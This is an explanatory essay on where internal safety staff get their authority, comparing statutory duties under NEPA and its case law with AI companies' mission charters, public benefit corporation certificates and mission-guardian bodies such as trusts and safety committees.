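# Statutory duties and company charters as sources of authority for internal safety staff

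## Where internal safety staff get their authority

Internal safety staff are employees whose job is to assess, and argue against, the harm that their own organisation's projects may do. Examples include an environmental analyst in a US federal agency that builds dams, a privacy officer in a department that collects personal data, and a safety researcher at a company that trains AI models. Most of them can only advise. Managers make the decisions, and they answer mainly for the production goal, which is whatever the organisation is rewarded for delivering, such as dams or timber at an agency, or products and revenue at a company. An adviser who wants to slow a manager down therefore looks for a mandate, a written text that binds the manager too. In US agencies the mandate is often a statute, such as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In AI companies it may be a mission statement,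 a purpose written into the company's founding document, the terms of a trust or a published safety policy.

In *Offices of Goodness*, the legal scholar Margo Schlanger (2014) describes the government version of this job. She uses the title's term for small offices that Congress or a president sets up inside an agency to look after a value that is "less than central" to the agency's work. Their staff give advice and do not run operations. Schlanger argues that unless such an office is meant to be cosmetic, someone has to prepare its tools carefully and work deliberately to maintain its influence.

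AI companies face the same conflict in a commercial form. Brian Israel, general counsel of the AI company Anthropic, told TIME in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer is a clear economic advantage, but that the more time safety researchers spend testing a finished model, the more confident they can be that a launch would be safe. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

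### One objection in two organisations

Suppose a fisheries biologist works for an agency with a long history of building dams. Eric Biber, a scholar of environmental law, describes such an agency in Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* Its staff are civil engineers who are trained to build large structures and tend to give little weight to fish. The biologist reads the plan for a new dam and writes to the project manager, "This is not ready to go ahead," because nobody has studied whether salmon can get past it.

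She can cite the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on January 1, 1970. She may also owe her job to it, since, as Biber points out, an agency that has to study fish has to hire people who know about fish. She needs section 102 in particular. As amended in 2023, it requires a "responsible official" to produce a detailed statement, known as an environmental impact statement, before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must cover the foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm and a reasonable range of alternatives, including the effects of not building.

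The head of the lead agency must obtain comments on the statement from every federal agency with jurisdiction or special expertise. The statement and comments go to the president, the Council on Environmental Quality (a White House body that NEPA created) and the public, and they accompany the proposal through the agency's own review. The biologist's one sentence can therefore grow into a document read by her manager's superiors, other agencies and the public. Lawyers call such a clause an action-forcing provision because it makes an agency follow a set procedure before it acts, which applies a general policy to a particular dam. The clause does not give the biologist a veto, because an official who has written a full and honest statement may still build the dam.

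Two weeks before the launch of a new model, a safety researcher at an AI company writes the same sentence to her head of product. Her team has not finished testing whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

Internal safety staff can turn first to the mission charter, a company's public statement of its principles. The best-known example is the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, and its most useful line for them is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also commits to doing the research required to make artificial general intelligence safe, and defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the Charter has no counterpart to the responsible official, and no clause obliges the head of product to write a statement, consult anyone or wait.

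She could turn next to the certificate of incorporation, which creates a Delaware corporation and fixes its purpose and classes of shares. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a for-profit company to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in the certificate. This duty legally binds the board, but the head of product is not on the board, and the researcher probably has no meeting scheduled with it.

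Some AI companies also have a mission guardian, a person or body that investors did not choose and that can put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported from the company's 2026 prospectus that the trust holds a special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to focus on long-range decisions and stay out of day-to-day ones, so a dispute over a launch date might never reach them.

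OpenAI instead has a nonprofit parent with a Safety and Security Committee. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, the committee can halt the release of a model even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". These thresholds are part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. If the researcher's objection reaches the committee, somebody with power has to consider it, but the memorandum doesn't set out a way for an employee's memo to get there.

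### Two documents called a charter

The word "charter" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Corporate lawyers use it for the certificate of incorporation, as Anthropic did when it wrote that it had amended its "corporate charter" to create the trust's class of stock. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles on the company's website, and amending it does not change anyone's shares or votes.

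"Charter" has both meanings in the California memorandum, which records the terms on which the state's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. In paragraph 4, OpenAI agrees that its new public benefit corporation (PBC) will publish the "OpenAI Charter". In paragraph 19, the nonprofit agrees to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to any change to the mission in the "PBC Delaware charter". The notice rule covers this legal document and does not mention the charter on the website. Calling the website document a "mission charter" and the legal one a "certificate of incorporation" would reduce the risk of confusing them.

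"Fiduciary duty" also needs care, because the memorandum and the mission charter use it differently. The memorandum uses it in the legal sense, for a duty of loyalty and care that a court can hold a particular person to. Under Delaware law, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe such duties to its mission. The charter uses it for a duty to humanity that no named person owes and no one could sue over.

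### Enforceable and persuasive mandates

A mandate is enforceable if someone outside the chain of command can get a court or regulator to impose it, and persuasive if it changes a decision without either of them acting. A mandate can be enforceable without being persuasive, or persuasive without being enforceable.

A mandate can be enforceable even if nobody at the agency is persuaded by it. A dam agency could comply fully with NEPA, publish its environmental impact statement, and still build the dam exactly where its engineers first planned. Biber takes this worry seriously and asks whether the information would be anything more than useless paperwork to an agency that does not value the environment.

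A 2004 executive order by George W. Bush, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 102, has the opposite design. It directed four cabinet departments and the Environmental Protection Agency to apply environmental laws in a way that promoted "cooperative conservation" and included appropriate local participation. Its last section rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". An analyst at the Department of the Interior could show the order to her superior as an instruction from the president, but a rancher or a conservation group could not sue to enforce it.

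Many cases fall between persuasion and legal compulsion. Biber reports legal scholar Brad Karkkainen's argument that agencies design projects to do less damage, or add measures to offset it, so that they don't have to prepare a full environmental impact statement. Because no judge has acted, the mandate counts as persuasive. But the managers may care no more about salmon than they did before. They want to avoid a slow and expensive procedure, which is hard to dodge partly because a court can enforce it. A manager who has come to share the biologist's view and one who only wants to avoid the procedure may approve the same redesigned dam, but they will behave differently once the procedure is no longer a threat.

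### Four questions to ask of a mandate

Four questions show what a given text is worth to the person citing it.

1. Who owes the duty? Under section 102 it is the responsible official, and under Delaware law it is the directors. In OpenAI's mission charter it is "we". The vaguer the answer, the easier it is for any one manager to treat an objection as somebody else's business.

2. Who outside can enforce it? Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim standing. Anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action could in principle bring a NEPA case under the older rules, which Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, sets out. President Trump signed the act of that name on 3 December 2026. Now only people who commented during the review and who allege direct harm may sue, and they have 150 days to do it, according to the law firm Foley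 & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). The balancing duty in a PBC has a much smaller set of enforcers: stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth where that is less. Anthropic joined the second group in November 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq, as reported in Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Members of the public are not on the list at all. Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public interest to sue, and he described PBC status as "a flexibility, not a mandate".

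3. What does a breach cost? The 2026 act shows why this needs asking separately. A court that finds a NEPA violation will now, by default, send the matter back to the agency with a schedule of no more than 180 days for correcting it, while the approval stays in force and work can continue, as National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* explains. Bookbinder, writing about the October draft, said that its judicial review section would leave NEPA "unenforceable". A group of environmental law scholars, in their November letter *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), headed one of their complaints "No Remedy for a Proven Violation". On the definition above, Bookbinder's word goes slightly too far, because a court can still order the agency to do the analysis. The duty remains enforceable and has become cheap to break. (The new rule concerns authorisations,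 such as permits. How it applies to a dam that an agency builds for itself is less clear.)

4. Who can rewrite the text? A manager who keeps losing arguments under a text has a reason to want a different text. No dam agency can amend NEPA. Congress can, and the 2026 act took years of negotiation, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, and then a 63–32 vote in the Senate, which Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) records, before it went to the House and the president. OpenAI's mission charter contains no requirement that anyone outside the company approve a change. A change to the mission in the PBC's certificate does need the nonprofit's written approval. Anthropic's trust has an override: a large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter the trustees' powers without their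 consent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the 2026 prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Separating the mandate from the employer

On these questions the biologist looks better placed than the researcher, even after the 2026 act, but the statute may not be the reason. Scholars have mostly studied statutory mandates in government agencies, while the evidence on mission charters comes from companies, so an apparent difference between the mandates may be due to the type of employer.

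The employers differ in important ways. A dam agency spends public money and has no competitor trying to build the same dam first, and its biologist owns no share of the project. An AI company has rivals, and its employees often own part of it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the company's staff joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing for his return, and TIME noted that those staff held valuable equity. NEPA also has a longer record, with more than half a century of disputes, while OpenAI's Charter dates only from 2018.

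A few kinds of case can distinguish the two explanations. In one, the same statute applies to different agencies. Section 102 binds "all agencies of the Federal Government" in identical words, so if analysts get projects changed in one agency but not in another, the wording cannot be the reason. Comparing agencies can show how much the employer matters, but not what the statute adds, because the statute binds all of them.

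It is useful to compare a private company under a statutory duty with one that has only a mission charter. The match will never be perfect, because companies with long-standing statutory safety duties tend to work in older industries, where inspectors and managers already share some idea of what an adequate test looks like. AI developers have much less of that shared understanding to rely on. Agency staff who have only an unenforceable text, like Bush's order, can also be compared with agency staff whose duties courts can enforce, which shows the effect of removing the court while keeping the same kind of employer.

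Researchers can also compare one organisation before and after its governing text changes. The 2026 act allows only a rough comparison of this kind for NEPA because, besides weakening the remedy, Congress reduced the number of projects that need review, added deadlines at each stage of a review and required the alternatives under study to fit the project sponsor's goals. If biologists start losing more of their arguments in 2028, the weaker remedy will be one of several possible causes.

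## How NEPA turns a policy into a duty that analysts can cite

On February 18, 1969, Senator Henry Jackson, who chaired the Senate's interior committee, introduced the bill that became NEPA. It told the Secretary of the Interior to carry out environmental research, and it set up a council to advise the president. It did not require anyone to review an individual project, according to *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, the Federal Highway Administration's history of the act, so a biologist at a dam agency could not have cited it against a dam. The review requirement came later that year, because the people working on the bill doubted that agencies would act on a statement of goals.

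### Why the drafters distrusted a declaration

Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University, was the committee's consultant. At its hearing on April 16, 1969, he told the senators that "a mere statement of desirable outcomes" would not be enough and that the country needed something "firm, clear, and operational". He suggested requiring agencies to include in any proposal an evaluation of its environmental effects. Jackson wanted one general rule for all agencies because amending their statutes one at a time would take far too long.

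William Van Ness, the committee's counsel, told the legal scholar Kalen that he and a colleague, Daniel Dreyfus, had prepared Caldwell for the hearing and more or less scripted the exchange (*Ecology Comes of Age*, 2011). They also drafted most of section 102. Dreyfus, who had a background in water projects, later recalled modelling the section on a 90-day review that such projects already went through. He wanted the environmental consequences to appear alongside the economic evaluation planners already wrote.

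Their doubts came from watching agencies at work. Caldwell (1979), in *Is NEPA Inherently Self-Defeating?*, described the Army Corps of Engineers, the Bureau of Reclamation and the federal highway and aviation agencies as deeply committed to public works. When criticized, such agencies commonly claimed that their founding statutes gave them no authority to consider environmental harm.

Before NEPA, courts sometimes allowed agencies to ignore environmental harm. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed nuclear power plants, which can release large amounts of heated water into rivers and bays. In *New Hampshire v. AEC* (1969), a federal appeals court held that the commission could consider only radiation hazards and ignore the heat. If a scientist on the commission's staff warned that fish were dying, her superiors could therefore treat the warning as legally irrelevant.

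*National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' report on Jackson's bill, describes a second obstacle: "Too often planning is the exclusive province of the engineer and cost analyst." A declaration of policy could give an agency full permission to consider fish, but it could not make anyone do so, and the agency might have nobody involved in planning who wanted to.

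### What section 102 added to section 101

Section 101 of the act is a declaration that commits the government to pursue six goals by "all practicable means", as long as these are "consistent with" other essential national policies. One of the goals is to act as trustee of the environment for later generations. An official who wants to build a dam can agree with all of this, because "practicable" and "consistent with" let him decide how much weight to give the river. Jackson said that without section 102, the "lofty declarations" of section 101 would be "nothing more than that". The federal appeals judge J. Skelly Wright (1971) later quoted the remark in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n*.

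Section 102(2) requires agencies to use the natural and social sciences in their planning and to find ways to give weight to values that nobody has quantified. It also requires them to produce the detailed statement, which had to cover five topics in the 1969 text: the environmental impact, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources.

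Caldwell explained that courts found this clause much easier to enforce than section 101 because a judge can check whether a statement exists and covers the five topics. It is much harder to check whether an official has used all practicable means to live in harmony with nature.

One change in the drafting still matters to analysts. The July 1969 version required the official to make a "finding" that the agency had studied the impact, that other stated considerations of national policy justified any harm it could not reasonably avoid, and that any irreversible commitments were "warranted". The enacted version requires a "detailed statement" instead. An official might have met the first requirement with a page of assurances, whereas a detailed statement needs data and people who can collect it. But the earlier version would also have made the official affirm that the harm was justified, which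 the final act does not require.

Senator Edmund Muskie, whose allies on the Senate's public works committee saw the environment as their territory, reportedly disliked the idea of agencies policing themselves. Kalen records that Muskie's staff also feared an agency might complete the process and then approve a harmful project for other reasons. The Supreme Court later confirmed that agencies may do this. An agency must obtain comments from other agencies, which partly addresses Muskie's objection, but none of those agencies can stop the project.

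The debate over NEPA was mostly about the new council. The historian J. Brooks Flippen, whom the Federal Highway Administration quotes, found that few legislators grasped the importance of the impact statement required by section 102, and that no executive agency advised President Nixon against signing the act. Agencies were soon in court trying to escape section 102.

### From a biologist's warning to a lawsuit

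Suppose that the biologist's agency proposes its dam. It first decides how much study the project needs. Boling describes three levels of study in *Making the Connection*, which he wrote while he was a lawyer at the Council on Environmental Quality. Agencies exempt categories of routine action that normally do no significant harm. For doubtful cases, they write an environmental assessment, a short document that helps them decide whether a full impact statement is necessary. They write the full statement for actions with significant effects.

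Full statements are rare. In a 1993 survey that Boling cites, the council put the annual average at 508 statements and about 50,000 assessments. Most assessments end with a finding of no significant impact, often because the agency has promised measures to reduce the damage. The biologist and her manager will therefore probably argue first over the word "significant". The agency must write a full statement if she can show that the dam would cut salmon off from their spawning grounds; otherwise, her concern may get a few paragraphs in an assessment.

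Suppose she wins this argument and her findings go into a draft. Her manager can edit the draft, but not the comments that come back from outside the agency. Macbeth explains in *The National Environmental Policy Act After Five Years* that Congress brought other agencies into the process because most federal agencies lacked environmental expertise and had little concern for the environment. A separate statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review and comment on every impact statement. So if a scientist at another agency shares the biologist's worry about salmon, that agency may raise the same objection in comments that accompany the proposal.

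The responsible official then decides, and he may choose the dam. NEPA contains no clause allowing people to sue, so challengers use the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which allows a person harmed by a final agency action to challenge it in court. The judge can set the action aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", or if the agency skipped a procedure that the law requires. The judge usually reviews the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided, instead of holding a trial with witnesses, and asks whether the agency took what courts call a "hard look" at the consequences.

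Here the biologist's warning becomes a legal risk for her manager. A private memo may never reach the judge, because agencies generally keep internal deliberations out of the record, but a fish survey in an appendix or a critical letter from another agency is normally included. If the final environmental impact statement ignores or contradicts either one, the challenger's lawyer can show the judge the discrepancy.

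This happened with Westway, a highway planned on landfill along the Hudson River in Manhattan. The impact statement described the water between the old piers as "biologically impoverished". Later sampling found large numbers of young striped bass there, and federal wildlife and fisheries agencies objected to the project. In *Sierra Club v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1983), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the landfill until the Corps had assessed the fish honestly. New York abandoned the highway in 1985.

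If the agency loses, the judge can send the decision back for more work (a remand) and either cancel the approval in the meantime or leave it standing. The judge can also issue an injunction, an order to stop. Injunctions have become harder to get. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a NEPA violation normally calls for one. As in any other case, the challenger must prove irreparable harm, among other things.

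Still, even a remand takes time. The biologist can tell her manager that a season of fish surveys now is cheaper than a lawsuit later, and he can accept that argument even if he doesn't care about salmon.

### What the courts enforced

The leverage depended on judges enforcing section 102, and for the first eighteen months nobody knew whether they would. The test case concerned a nuclear plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs on Chesapeake Bay. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's new rules, its staff would write an environmental statement for each plant to accompany the licence application. But the board that decided on the licence did not have to consider the statement, however good it was, unless somebody raised an environmental issue at the hearing.

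In *Calvert Cliffs*, decided on July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the rules. Wright called the act's general policy "flexible" and wrote that it might not require a particular result in a particular case, but that the act's procedures "establish a strict standard of compliance". He wrote that the commission could not simply sit back "like an umpire" and settle whatever disputes the parties brought to it. It had to consider environmental values itself at every distinct stage beyond its staff's evaluation.

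*Calvert Cliffs* may be the most useful NEPA ruling for internal staff. They share the duty to write the environmental impact statement, and the court held that their superiors have a duty to consider it.

The commission also lost on water quality, which it had refused to examine where another agency's standards already covered it. Wright found this refusal to be in "fundamental conflict" with the act, which calls for weighing benefits against environmental harm case by case. According to Resources (1971), the commission now had to determine a broad range of "conventional" environmental consequences for each nuclear plant. The court ordered the commission to write new rules but did not forbid the plant. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) read the ruling as putting all other federal agencies on notice.

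Plenty of them needed it. Macbeth lists the ways in which agencies tried to avoid the duty in its first five years:

- The Federal Power Commission let companies that wanted a licence draft the impact statement themselves. A court stopped this in 1972, because an applicant's statement was likely to rest on self-serving assumptions.
- The Federal Highway Administration tried to hand the work to the states that were asking it for money. Some courts allowed this if federal officials stayed involved, and by 1975 others were demanding that they genuinely take part in the writing.
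- The Army Corps of Engineers argued that existing water pollution law already dealt with discharges into rivers. It lost.
- EPA argued that its own statutes already required an equivalent analysis. It was one of the few agencies to succeed.

### What the courts refused to enforce

Through the 1970s, courts had not settled whether they could overturn a terrible decision by an agency that had studied the harm thoroughly and published everything. Wright had allowed for this where an agency clearly gave too little weight to environmental values, and Caldwell could cite several appeals courts that had been willing to review decisions on their merits for serious neglect of section 101.

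In January 1980, the Supreme Court left courts little room to overturn an agency's decision on its merits under NEPA. *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* concerned low-income housing on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had considered other sites and rejected them, partly because moving the project would delay it by two years or more. The appeals court thought the department should have given environmental factors decisive weight. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a court's job under NEPA is over once it is satisfied that the agency has considered the environmental consequences.

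Kalen thinks this is a poor foundation for such an important rule. The justices had no full briefing and heard no oral argument. Their analysis takes up one paragraph, and a majority had signed on by the day after the draft circulated. He argues from the legislative history that Congress meant section 101 to bind agencies in substance. The history gives him a good deal of support, since Jackson described the policy statement as a mandate. But the Court has repeated its view many times since, so an analyst who relied on Kalen's reading in an argument with her agency's lawyers would lose.

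In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in a valley in Washington State that a large herd of mule deer used. An appeals court had ruled that the agency needed a complete plan for reducing the damage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agency had to discuss ways of protecting the deer but didn't have to adopt any. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the agency could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the entire herd to be lost.

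A Forest Service biologist could therefore cite NEPA to get the deer counted. She could not cite it to save them.

### Tellico Dam and the duty to refrain

Courts stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee twice, under two different environmental statutes. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the dam, on the Little Tennessee River, in 1967. Opponents sued under NEPA in 1971. TVA had no adequate impact statement and argued that the act did not apply to a project already under way. In January 1972 a federal court ordered construction to stop.

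The order lasted until late 1973, when the court accepted TVA's final statement and TVA could go back to work. The statement only had to be complete enough, and it did not show that the dam was a good idea.

In August 1973, while the order was still in force, David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found a small unfamiliar fish in the river. It became known as the snail darter. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Its Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions do not jeopardise the continued existence of an endangered species. The government listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued again in 1976.

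By now the dam was nearly complete. The trial judge refused to halt it for that reason, though he agreed that closing it would probably wipe out the fish. An appeals court overruled him in January 1977, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill* on June 15, 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that it might seem curious to stop a dam on which Congress had spent more than $100 million to save a three-inch fish. But he concluded that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost", and that courts could not weigh the fish against the money.

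TVA could end the NEPA order by writing a better document, because NEPA required it to study the harm. No document could end the second order, because section 7 prohibits agency actions that would jeopardise the species, and TVA's action would.

The duty to refrain provoked a much stronger reaction. In November 1978 Congress set up a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt projects from section 7. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, and its members also criticised the dam on economic grounds. Congress then attached a clause to a spending bill that ordered TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. President Carter signed the bill on September 25, 1979, and TVA closed the gates that November.

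The case shows how the two duties can work together. NEPA could not have saved the river, but it delayed the dam for almost two years, and in that time somebody found the fish. Congress passed the law that protected the fish soon after the order ended, while the dam was still unfinished. An analyst who gets a project delayed for more study may gain time for a stronger argument to emerge. One dam can't prove that weaker duties are less likely to be repealed, and section 7 has stayed in force for other projects.

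### How often agencies are sued, and how often they lose

How much the threat of a lawsuit matters depends on how likely one is, and lawsuits are rare relative to the number of NEPA documents. In *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 94 NEPA cases filed in 2011, down from an average of 129 a year between 2001 and 2008. The council's older survey counted about 50,000 documents a year, which works out to roughly two or three lawsuits for every thousand assessments and statements. This is only a rough guide because the counts come from different years.

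Lawsuits are more common for big projects. In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023), Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University looked at 355 projects that completed full impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents took 28% of them to court, and most of those cases included a NEPA claim. A manager in charge of a pipeline or a large dam therefore has good reason to expect a lawsuit, unlike one who is replacing a footbridge.

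Agencies won about 80% of the 387 NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022, according to *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting. On average, 4.2 years passed between a project's approval and the end of the appeal.

The institute presents these numbers as evidence of wasted time, but agencies may also win because the threat of a lawsuit has already made them do the analysis properly. Win rates can't show which explanation is right, since the cases that a careful statement prevented never appear in the data. For the manager, the delay may matter more than the verdict, because he will probably win but it may take four years.

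All of these counts end before the changes of 2025 and 2026, which have shifted the odds further towards agencies.

### How the duty shrank without repeal

Section 102(2)(C) still requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement, but how much they have to include, who writes the instructions and what happens when a statement falls short have all changed.

Congress first cut back NEPA's requirements in June 2023, in a law to raise the federal debt ceiling. The law limited most impact statements to 150 pages, plus appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them. A developer can go to court if the agency misses the deadline, so the manager now risks a lawsuit from opponents if the study is thin and from the developer if it is late. Developers may also draft the statement themselves under the agency's supervision. A court condemned a similar practice in 1972, but the agency must now evaluate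 the draft independently and take responsibility for it.

The 2023 law also weakens the biologist's complaint that nobody has studied the salmon. When an agency decides what level of review a project needs, it does not have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable. A gap in knowledge used to be a fairly strong argument for doing the research, but she now also has to explain why the answer could affect the choice and why it is worth the wait.

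The Supreme Court went further on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency that regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because it did not fully examine the extra drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil at its destination. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse.

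Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on a statement's scope and detail. An agency may leave out the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if its own project makes them more likely. The other three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the board didn't have to study the effects of what other people might do with the oil, because it had no power to reject a railway for that reason.

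Either way, an analyst at the board who warned about pollution from distant refineries would now be raising an issue that her agency may lawfully leave out. Kavanaugh added that even when an impact statement is flawed, a court need not overturn the project's approval unless there is reason to think a better statement might have changed the agency's decision. This is awkward for a law about gathering information, because the challenger has to suggest how a missing study would have affected the decision before anyone has done the study.

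The third change removed the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which for more than four decades had specified how every agency was to carry out section 102. For example, they required an official to choose from the range of alternatives discussed in the environmental documents. The regulations were valuable to an analyst because they gave detailed instructions that her own agency had not written and could not amend.

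The council's regulations had a weaker legal basis than it appeared, because they rested mainly on an order that President Carter issued in 1977. In *Administering the National Environmental Policy Act*, Colburn (2015) pointed out that NEPA describes the council as an adviser to the president and never clearly gives it the power to make binding rules. He also argued that a president who wanted to strengthen NEPA could use the same authority Carter had used.

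On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's order and told the council to propose withdrawing the regulations. The regulations ceased to apply on April 11, 2025, and the council made the withdrawal final in January 2026, all without needing a vote in Congress.

Agencies have since worked from their own procedures, most of which they rewrote in the summer of 2025. Several moved much of the detail from formal regulations into handbooks, which are easier to change. An analyst who wants to hold her manager to a particular step may now find that the agency can rewrite that step itself.

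The 2026 permitting act then made losing in court less serious for agencies. In a permit dispute, a lawyer can still show that the agency's final statement doesn't match the biologist's fish survey, but the permit will usually stay in force while the agency corrects the statement.

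## What environmental analysts achieved inside agencies

The biologist's warning about lawsuits helps her only if managers act on it. Within two years of NEPA's passage, researchers began checking whether managers did. The best-known study is Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), which covers the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. In the 2010 review *The National Environmental Policy Act*, the legal scholar Mandelker calls it the most careful and comprehensive study of NEPA's influence on federal agencies. Like most researchers, Taylor concluded that NEPA's effect was moderately positive.

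### Why analysts and litigants needed each other

According to Mandelker, Taylor traced NEPA's successes and failures to how much autonomy and influence the environmental analysts had, and to the internal pressures that shaped each agency's reaction to their findings. External pressures also mattered, and the two kinds of pressure depended on each other.

The dam agency shows how that could work. The biologist sees the plans early, when moving the dam only requires redrawing a map, but she can't sue her employer and the project engineer can overrule her. A fishing club can sue, but it probably hears about the dam late and has no fish survey of its own. The club's lawyer could use her survey in a lawsuit, which gives the engineer a reason to read it.

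This also gives the analyst something to bargain with. When an engineer wants to keep his schedule and she wants a fish ladder, she can offer him an environmental impact statement that will stand up in court or, if he changes the design enough, a finding that the project doesn't need a full statement.

Andrews (1976), in *Agency Responses to NEPA*, described bargains of this kind between agencies. The Soil Conservation Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, helped local groups build small dams and deepen or straighten streams. It could agree on a design and some protective measures with the fish and wildlife agencies, then classify the project as having no significant effect. This might benefit the fish, but other agencies and the public weren't necessarily involved, so harm to anything other than fish and wildlife might never come up. In 2010 Mandelker called such findings the strategy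 of choice for complying with NEPA.

### What managers reported in 1971

Andrews also collected data relevant to Taylor's explanation. In October 1971, three months after *Calvert Cliffs*, he sent a questionnaire to every district engineer in the Corps and every state head of the Soil Conservation Service. Between 75% and 90% of them answered each question.

NEPA's reported direct effect was small. It had made a substantive difference to about 6% of the Corps' authorised projects, and in more than 60% of those cases the difference was a postponement. So the Corps had cancelled or significantly changed a little over 2% of its projects at most. The Service's figures were almost the same.

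The affected Corps projects were concentrated in districts where opponents had sued. Only 27% of the districts that replied had faced a NEPA lawsuit, but those districts contained every cancelled project, 58% of the postponed ones and 35% of those that the Corps had significantly changed. Managers attributed few of the significant changes to a court ruling. Andrews inferred that lawsuits may have done much more good indirectly than in the projects they challenged. This fits Taylor's account, in which engineers who have seen one dam challenged in court listen more carefully to concerns about the next.

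The link between lawsuits and affected projects is somewhat weaker than Andrews suggests. He writes that an "overwhelming proportion" of the affected projects lay in districts with lawsuits, but his figure is 55%, about double what an even spread would give. The excess is small for significantly changed projects, which matter most to an analyst who wants a better dam rather than no dam. Opponents presumably also sued over the worst projects, some of which might have run into trouble anyway.

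The figures on effort are a little harder to explain away. Districts that had faced a lawsuit reported spending 32% more effort than other districts on impact statements for controversial projects, and 11% more on those for uncontroversial projects, where a lawsuit was much less likely.

The Corps responded to NEPA faster than the Service did. Opponents sued the Corps six times in NEPA's first eight months, and by the end of 1971 the Corps had lost at least eight cases and filed 435 impact statements. The Service had a similar backlog of 1,000 to 1,200 projects but had filed only 87. It faced its first NEPA suit in late 1971, over Chicod Creek in North Carolina. After a court ruled against it in early 1972, the Service rewrote its procedures, and by 1974 they were comparable to the Corps'. Andrews treats the evidence that the ruling led to the rewrite as circumstantial.

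The Corps was also larger than the Service and had more freedom to change its programme, and its leaders saw NEPA as an opportunity. Its director of civil works told Congress that the act had given the Corps "the authority to spend money, time and effort in this field". The Service's leaders maintained until 1974 that the act only reinforced what they already did, and for at least two years they asked for no extra staff or money to carry it out. Analysts at both agencies could cite section 102, but the Service's leaders had told everyone that nothing needed to change.

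By 1974 the Corps was putting more than a third of its study funds into urban projects such as wastewater management. It had also proposed buying flood-plain land in three places instead of building anything. Andrews (1976) credited NEPA with only part of this shift, explaining that an increasingly urban population might oppose the Corps' traditional flood-control projects and that the agency had astutely looked for more popular work. *Can Organizations Change?* (Mazmanian and Nienaber, 1979) is a book-length study of environmental protection and citizen participation at the Corps.

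### Delay

In *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (1976), the political scientists Friesema and Culhane looked more closely at individual decisions. They read several hundred impact statements and took part as outside commentators in about 100 reviews, which 20 lead agencies ran for projects in 30 states. They estimated that agencies had altered their decisions "to some degree" in about half of the cases.

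This is a much higher rate than Andrews found, but the figures measure different things. Andrews asked managers about all their authorised projects, many of which the agencies had largely planned before NEPA. Friesema and Culhane were estimating their own success in cases that had attracted at least two skilled critics. Their phrase "some degree" could also include a minor change.

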